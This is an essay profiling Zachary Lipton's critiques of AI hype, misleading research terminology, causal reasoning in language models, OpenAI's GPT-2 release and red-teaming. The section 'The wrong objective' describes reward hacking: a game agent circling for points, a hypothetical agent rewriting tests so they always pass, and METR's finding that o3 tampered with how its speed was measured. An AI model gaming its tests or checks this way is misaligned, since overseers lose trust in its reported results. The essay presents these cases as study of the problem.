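Their chief complaint about language is about what they call a suggestive definition, a technical name that implies an ability nobody has demonstrated. Lipton told Natarajan that peer reviewers will challenge a claim that a program understands what it reads, but may let it through if it is hidden in the name of the task. He would have said "passage-based question answering" where his colleagues said "reading comprehension", and "slot filling" where they said "natural language understanding". Other names in the paper include "thought vectors", the "consciousness prior", and techniques called "curiosity" and "fear".

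"Reading comprehension" is the best of these examples because Danqi Chen and colleagues, whose study Lipton and Steinhardt cite, had checked how much comprehension a widely used test required. Programs taking the test answered questions about news articles. Chen and colleagues found that 73 percent of the questions needed only one sentence of the article and 2 percent needed more than one. The remaining 25 percent were ambiguous or contained errors about which person or thing a word referred to. Simple programs also did better than the elaborate neural networks researchers had built for the test. A high score was therefore poor evidence of comprehension.

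Comparisons with people can mislead in a similar way. A 2017 article in *Nature* reported "dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer". Lipton and Steinhardt replied that the program and the dermatologists were doing different jobs. The program had a low error rate on test pictures drawn from the same source as its training pictures, whereas a dermatologist has to handle whatever cases patients bring. They considered another paper's claim to beat people more careful because it was limited to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Journalists still wrote that image classifiers surpassed human abilities, even though other researchers had shown one labelling Asian people in red clothes as ping-pong balls.

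They also object to "suitcase words", the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's term for words that pack several meanings together. For example, a machine-learning researcher can use "generalization" to mean that a system does well on new examples from the same source as its training examples. Most people would take it to mean that the system works in a different hospital or country, so anyone who confuses the two meanings will overestimate the system.

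Lipton and Steinhardt give Bostrom as one of their examples. In *Superintelligence*, he makes the rate at which a machine's intelligence grows equal to the "optimization power" applied to it divided by its resistance to improvement. They remark that he assumes, without arguing for it, that one number can measure intelligence and another optimization power. The remark is a single sentence in a paper about other things, but it engages with the intelligence explosion, which Lipton's 2017 post did not. It is a fair criticism of the equation, but it does less to weaken the worry behind the equation, since a machine could become dangerously good at many separate tasks even if no single scale could rank its intelligence.

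The evidence that misleading language does harm is thinner. Lipton and Steinhardt point to a European Parliament report that considered what rules should apply if robots "become or are made self-aware", and they think it likely that human-sounding terms in scientific papers were partly to blame. That may be so, but films about self-aware robots are much older than the papers. They acknowledge that they are speculating when they call these habits a growing trend, and they quote a similar complaint Drew McDermott made about AI research in 1976, which suggests that the habits are at least forty years old.

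Some readers of Lipton and Steinhardt's drafts objected that the field might progress faster if researchers worked quickly and less carefully. The 2012 paper that began the deep learning boom had combined several techniques without testing each separately, and researchers later found some of them unnecessary. Lipton and Steinhardt conceded that waiting for those tests might not have been worthwhile. This is a decent defence of hasty experiments, but it hardly excuses a misleading name, because an accurate one takes no longer to write.

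### Machine learning or AI?

Lipton had the same suspicion of the term "AI". He told Natarajan that it once covered a wide range of methods, and that the dominant systems were long lists of handwritten rules. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, searched through possible moves and used no machine learning. Researchers gave systems human-sounding names and made sensational forecasts, and others began to avoid the term "AI", but it was back by 2018. Lipton said that progress on particular tasks had been real but the nature of the research had not changed, and that start-ups chose web addresses ending in ".ai" over ".ml" because the choice affected their valuations.

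Lipton did not want to ban the word "AI". He liked the definition given by Andrew Moore, a former dean at Carnegie Mellon, who described AI as the work of making computers do things that until recently seemed to require human intelligence. Because what counts as AI under this definition keeps changing, Lipton thought it suited an academic community but was too vague to describe any specific technology.

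Michael Jordan, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, had made a related argument that spring. *We Call Them AI But That Confuses and Distracts Us* (DeLong, 2018) reproduced his warning that the public conversation about AI, with its hopes and fears about superhuman machines, could keep people from noticing the large decision-making systems already entering their lives. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang went further, saying that "artificial intelligence" was a poor choice of words in the 1950s and that "applied statistics" would have been right (quoted in Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*). Lipton's own example of Deep Blue counts against that suggestion, because its search was AI by any common usage but was not statistics.

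Artzi (2025), in *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI*, observed that researchers' frustration with the term "AI" had done little to reduce its use. He found a later essay by Jordan interesting partly because the world had gone in a completely different direction.

### Snake oil and newspapers

Lipton took the complaint to a business audience on 13 September 2018, at MIT Technology Review's EmTech conference. He said it was getting harder to tell a real advance from "snake oil". According to MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence is often overhyped* (2018), the danger was that people would trust algorithms too much to drive cars or diagnose patients, when many such systems needed vast amounts of data and performed badly when conditions changed. Lipton added that policymakers don't read the scientific literature but "do read the clickbait that goes around". He called himself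 "a pebble in a stream" and did not expect to change much.

He blamed journalists as well as companies. In a *Guardian* essay excerpted in Memex's *The unhinged discourse around AI*, Oscar Schwartz describes Lipton watching one story turn from "interesting-ish research" into "sensationalized crap". Lipton told Natarajan that companies put their own unreviewed work on their blogs or took it straight to reporters, who paraphrased it, and that others then paraphrased the reporters.

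Research on the British press supports this account quite well. Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in December 2018, examined eight months of AI coverage in six news outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the distinct sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Brennen and Nielsen concluded that the coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI's value and abilities, with little acknowledgement of the debates over its effects.

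Research does not support the idea that the press was obsessed with doom. In *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, Nielsen quotes Lipton's "sensationalised crap" alongside complaints from people in the industry who feel that reporters write only about killer robots, but he says most studies find the opposite. A Canadian team described their country's technology news as optimistic and found very few critical voices in it. A review of 30 published studies found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing". Early work on British headlines about generative AI did find that they swung between promise and danger, but the later count by Allaham and colleagues, in which existential risk was a minor topic, is consistent with Nielsen's view.

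Lipton had always mentioned both utopia and doomsday, so this corrects only his emphasis. But his most prominent example in 2017 was a magazine article about Musk and the apocalypse, when a company's press release printed as news would have been more typical. These studies measured topics, sources and tone but did not count false statements, so they cannot show how much misinformation there was.

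### Causal reasoning since 2018

The claims about ability have held up less well than the claims about language. The chief reason is that a language model is also a fitted function, which takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next word. The text itself supplies the training examples, because each prediction can be compared with the word that actually follows. Companies then train the model further on people's ratings and on tasks with answers they can check, again by adjusting the numbers in θ.

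"Function fitting" describes how engineers build a system. It puts no obvious limit on what the system can do, because any ability to take in a question and give back an answer is a function, including an economist's ability to judge a policy. Whether training produces a good version of that function depends on the data, the size of the model and the training method, so nobody could have settled the question in 2018 from the term alone.

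Text also turned out to be a better source of causal knowledge than a table of scores. It contains reports of a great many experiments, as well as the background fact that schools tend to tutor pupils who are behind. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) reviews several attempts to use this knowledge. In one, GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of social science experiments, often more reliably than human experts. Some of the experiments were unpublished, so the model could not have read their results. Another study found that language models could predict the outcomes of field experiments in economics but did less well when gender, ethnicity or social norms were involved.

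In 2026 *Nature* published *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*. Predicting experimental results comes close to the question Lipton said machines could not answer. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites that paper, along with a July report from the Forecasting Research Institute that AI models had probably matched superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction, on its ForecastBench test. However, an experiment is much smaller in scope than a national policy, and a forecaster can often be right about what will happen without knowing why.

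Other researchers are less impressed. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues that a model may produce survey answers that look just like people's without being able to predict how an intervention would change them. This is the gap between 59 and 65 in the school example.

Language models also struggle with counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) treats this as the clearest sign that they struggle with causal reasoning. It attributes the difficulty to training text, which is likely to contain a factual question along with its answer. If someone changes the premise, the familiar answer is wrong, and the model has to notice the change and work out what follows from it. A model that understood the causes would answer both the factual and the altered version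 correctly, while one that had learned the usual answer would get only the factual version right. *The Illusion of What If* (August 2026) also concerns a "breakdown" of counterfactual reasoning.

These tests are an uncertain guide to Lipton's policy question. *METER* (2026), for example, has 4,145 short texts, each with multiple-choice questions about what caused what, what a new event would change, and what would have happened under other conditions. In one case the model must infer that a heart procedure clears a blocked artery, restoring blood flow. The passage supplies the causal rules and the model applies them, but someone predicting the effects of a new tax has no such passage. A model might therefore fail these tests through careless reading and still forecast policies well, or pass them and forecast badly.

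Lipton was right that causal questions are harder than pattern recognition, and models still get some of them wrong. He was wrong if he meant that fitted systems could not answer them. His statement to Natarajan that machines "still cannot" described 2018 and left room for change. But he used it as a reason not to take predictions about AI bosses seriously, and it would have had to stay true for much longer to support that argument.

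Lipton's objection to misleading names doesn't depend on what machine-learning systems turn out to be able to do. "Reading comprehension" was a bad name for a test that mostly required finding one sentence, and it still is, even though later models can answer difficult questions about long documents. The objection applies to sceptics' terms too. "Function fitting" accurately describes training, but it brings to mind drawing a line through points on a graph, and so it suggests, without any argument, that the resulting ability is modest.

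## Did his views change as language models improved?

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several connected paragraphs of English. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says OpenAI trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI kept the full model private because of "concerns about malicious applications" and released a much smaller one.

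Within days of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, Lipton published a post on Approximately Correct called *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*. GPT-2 was a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT, so the post is a useful baseline for judging whether his views later changed.

### An ordinary step forward

Lipton began with how such a model works. It breaks the probability of a whole text into a product:

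P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one word given all the words before it. To write text, a program picks a likely next word, adds it to the end and repeats. Researchers can also adjust the trained model for another job.

None of this was new. In 2018 the research group AllenNLP released ELMo, trained on a billion words, and Google followed with BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. That December another Google team trained a similar model on piano music. Lipton, a former saxophonist, didn't usually get excited about computer-generated music, but he admitted that the long-range coherence of these pieces surprised him.

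He called GPT-2's results "interesting but not surprising". He thought it was the kind of good work that any of dozens of strong laboratories might produce within a month or two. His phrase "slightly bigger" understated the model's size, since GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as OpenAI's previous model and over four times as many as the largest BERT. But he was right that OpenAI had mostly scaled up a known method.

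One of his readers, who ran a centre for health communication at Northwestern University, suggested that Lipton had lost perspective. The reader had published on machine learning decades earlier and knew some of the recent methods, but had no idea that programs could write long passages as coherent as GPT-2's. Lipton agreed that the public should hear about the state of the art, though he thought a splashy press release was the wrong way to tell them. The reader had the stronger argument, because Lipton was judging how far GPT-2 had advanced beyond the previous month's research, while most people had last looked years before and didn't know that programs had reached this level.

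### Was it worth withholding?

Lipton accepted that fabricated text posed a risk to society. He had thought so since 2015, when he trained neural networks to write fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He objected to OpenAI behaving as though its technology were special, and asked what withholding one model achieved if everyone else in the field was building the same thing.

Lipton allowed that OpenAI's staff might be sincerely worried. He also saw some truth in machine-learning researcher Anima Anandkumar's accusation that the company was using danger as clickbait, and he suspected that it had orchestrated the coverage. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* supports part of this, reporting that OpenAI had emailed selected journalists in advance on condition that they publish nothing before an agreed time. But the article calls this normal practice.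 The embargo explains why the stories all appeared on the same day, but it doesn't show that OpenAI exaggerated the danger.

A commenter named Kaj replied that OpenAI had already answered Lipton's question. Its announcement acknowledged that others could reproduce the model. The company hoped a delay would gain some time and start a discussion about when researchers should publish, like those already held in biology and computer security. Lipton answered that "attempting to address" a question was different from "convincingly answering" it. He still thought the publicity was unwarranted and that withholding this model accomplished nothing. He wanted a serious public conversation about the risks of machine learning, but said a "PR stunt" was no way to start one.

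Later events gave some support to both sides. A programmer trained a model of GPT-2's size that same year, which supports Lipton's point that OpenAI had no monopoly, although the copy seems to have been weaker than the original. But *Addendum* records that the programmer then decided not to release it, the sort of restraint OpenAI had said it wanted to encourage, and thanked the people whose arguments had contributed to the decision. The discussion Kaj expected also took place. For example, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued for withholding the model in reply to an earlier plea to publish it. OpenAI released the complete model in November 2019, after a nine-month delay, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. It is hard to say that the delay prevented anything in particular.

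### The wrong objective

Lipton also accused OpenAI of using its blog to get attention for immature work. One of his examples was *New York Times* coverage of what he called the "unsurprising finding" that a reinforcement learner given the wrong objective "will learn a policy that you won't be happy with". A reinforcement learner is a program that tries actions and adjusts its behaviour, or policy, to get more of a numerical reward.

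He was probably thinking of a program that learned to play the boat-racing video game *CoastRunners*, which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described in *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016). Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could keep circling and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into others and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 percent more than human players.

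Lipton was right that this should surprise nobody. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected reward, and if the reward leaves out something people care about, nothing in the search will add it. Safety researchers agree, but their case for existential risk starts from the difficulty of specifying what people want, and they expect the problem to get worse as the learner improves. Suppose a company rewards a programming agent for the share of tests its software passes.

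| Invented example | Tests passed (the reward) | Features that work |
|---|---|---|
| Hasty repair | 40% | 40% |
| Careful repair | 90% | 90% |
| Rewriting the tests so that they always pass | 100% | 0% |

An agent that can only manage the first two options will learn to make careful repairs, and its employer will conclude that the reward is good. A more capable agent that discovers it can edit the tests will get the full reward for doing nothing useful, and trials of the weaker agent would not have revealed this problem.

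Jacob Steinhardt, Lipton's co-author on *Troubling Trends*, later helped to demonstrate this. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained learners of varying ability on slightly wrong rewards. The more capable learners often collected more reward while doing worse at the intended task, and in some cases performance dropped abruptly as ability increased. In a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, a larger network learned to stop some cars from joining a motorway, which kept the average high but left those cars waiting.

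By 2025, advanced language models were also cheating on programming and research tasks, according to *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by the evaluation group METR. When asked to make a program run faster, OpenAI's o3 found and returned the answer the scoring system had already computed, and tampered with how its speed was measured. It cheated in about 30 percent of its runs on one set of tasks and in less than 1 percent on another. METR suggested one possible reason for the difference: the model could see exactly how its work would be scored on the first set.

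Saying that a bad objective produces bad behaviour doesn't help explain why the same model cheated much more on some tasks than on others. An agent that cheated on only one task in a hundred would still cheat 10,000 times in a million tasks. A faulty reward in training is a likely cause of the cheating, though METR's findings don't establish this, and cheating on a task is far from threatening humanity. But the findings make it hard to maintain that the subject wasn't worth newspaper coverage.

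### Two interviews before ChatGPT

In 2022 Lipton was still talking mainly about the weaknesses of machine learning. On 27 January he appeared on the TWIML AI podcast episode *AI Rewind 2021* (2022), whose programme notes list a "recent slowdown in innovation" and "NLP Eating AI" among the themes. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of the field that deals with text, whose methods were spreading to other branches. The notes don't attribute the claim of a slowdown to Lipton, but it would fit what he wrote about GPT-2. On the same day OpenAI introduced InstructGPT, a model trained on people's ratings and the closest forerunner of ChatGPT. InstructGPT also combined existing methods, so innovation may well have been slowing even though the systems were about to become much more useful.

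Around this time he told *Fortune* that most "explainable A.I.", software meant to give reasons for its answers, was "nonsense". He said radiologists had been asking him for help because their hospitals had installed such systems and the explanations made no sense or were irrelevant to what they wanted to know.

On 13 October 2022, less than seven weeks before ChatGPT came out, The Gradient Podcast released *Where Machine Learning Falls Short*, an interview with Lipton. Its outline includes flaws in question-answering research, the difficulty of making causal claims, and "ML solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as though better machine learning would solve them. He had raised several of these subjects years earlier.

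The interview also covered his experiments on what language models learn. For *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton hid either the question or the passage from programs taking reading tests. On 14 of the 20 tasks in one collection, programs that never saw the question still got more than half the answers right. *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* (Krishna, Bigham and Lipton, 2021) dealt with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model reads a great deal of text before it learns a specific job. Models pretrained on documents made of random strings of letters, then taught to summarise, did nearly as well as models pretrained on real text. This counted against the common assumption that models summarised well because of knowledge they had picked up during pretraining.

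This striking result is a good reason to distrust easy explanations, but it applies to models that are later trained on many examples of the task. ChatGPT's users simply asked for a summary or the answer to a history question, and no model could have learned history from random letters. The experiment therefore didn't show that language models in general gain no knowledge from their training text.

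### After ChatGPT

Lipton's few press comments from 2023 are brief and fairly dry. Carnegie Mellon University lists two of them among his media appearances, and neither suggests alarm or concerns extinction. He told the *New York Times* that AI would affect work that was "more repetitive, more formulaic, more generic". When OpenAI's board briefly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman, that November, Lipton told CNBC he imagined that Microsoft might ask for a board seat next time it put $15 billion into a start-up.

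The most substantial evidence from this period is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?*, which Michael Feffer wrote with Lipton and three others. According to the website of Lipton's research group, ACMI Lab, they posted it in January 2024 and presented it that year at a conference on AI, ethics and society. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. The practice is well established in computer security, and by 2024 companies and governments were presenting it as a main safeguard for AI.

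Feffer and colleagues examined how companies had red-teamed their models and surveyed the research on red-teaming. They found little agreement on its purpose, what testers should attack, who should do the testing, what resources they should have, or what should happen when they found something. They thought red-teaming could be valuable and that companies might be doing it well in private, but that offering it as the answer to every possible risk came close to "security theater", a show of safety that protects nobody. They wrote a list of questions for anyone planning a red-teaming exercise.

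As in *Troubling Trends*, Lipton objects here to an impressive name that may have little behind it. The paper is milder than his 2019 post on GPT-2, which mocked a company for handling risk badly, and it looks at how companies might handle it better. Some of the difference may be due to Feffer, the first author, or to academic papers leaving less room for jokes than blogs do. The paper takes the risks of generative AI seriously, as Lipton had already done when he wrote about fake reviews.

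His other research at this time dealt with a more everyday fault, language models making claims that their sources don't support. *GenAudit* (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024), which he co-wrote, describes a tool that checks a language model's answer against the document it is supposed to rely on. The tool points to supporting evidence and suggests removing or correcting claims that have none. Such errors matter a great deal in medicine, where Lipton was by then selling a product.

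### Lipton as an executive

Abridge's note-taking software fits Lipton's earlier view that machine learning was good at specialised tasks, but the company depends on language models and works closely with the industry he used to criticise. In October 2025, six years after accusing OpenAI of persistently mishandling the press, he was a guest on *Episode 7* of its podcast, recorded live at its developer conference. Abridge's *OpenAI Podcast* (2025) quotes him as taking a "broader view" of how to support doctors throughout patient visits.

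His public tone has changed, and he seems to accept that language models made a large practical difference. Building With AI's *How Abridge Scaled to a $5.3B Valuation* lists "how ChatGPT changed the game for healthcare" among the subjects he discussed. But the wording is the programme's, and a podcast about a successful company is unlikely to spend much time criticising machine-learning solutionism. He might be less positive in a seminar.

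He also has a commercial interest in how people see AI. Abridge, valued at $5.3 billion for its medical software, does better if hospitals believe that the technology is capable and safe. Its *Barrchives Podcast* (2025), which announces another of his interviews, promises to reveal how the company built "the most advanced AI in healthcare". Lipton may not have written that line, but in 2019 he blamed corporate blogs for much of the nonsense in the news. His commercial interest is a reason to be cautious about any reassurance he gives now, but it can't explain his 2017 attack on talk of the singularity, because Abridge did not exist until 2018.

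There is very little evidence of whether Lipton's views on human extinction from AI have changed. He doesn't seem to have published an essay or given an interview about it since 2022. His work at Abridge doesn't settle the question, since someone can build a business on language models and still think the singularity quasi-religious, and many people who run AI companies say they fear the technology.
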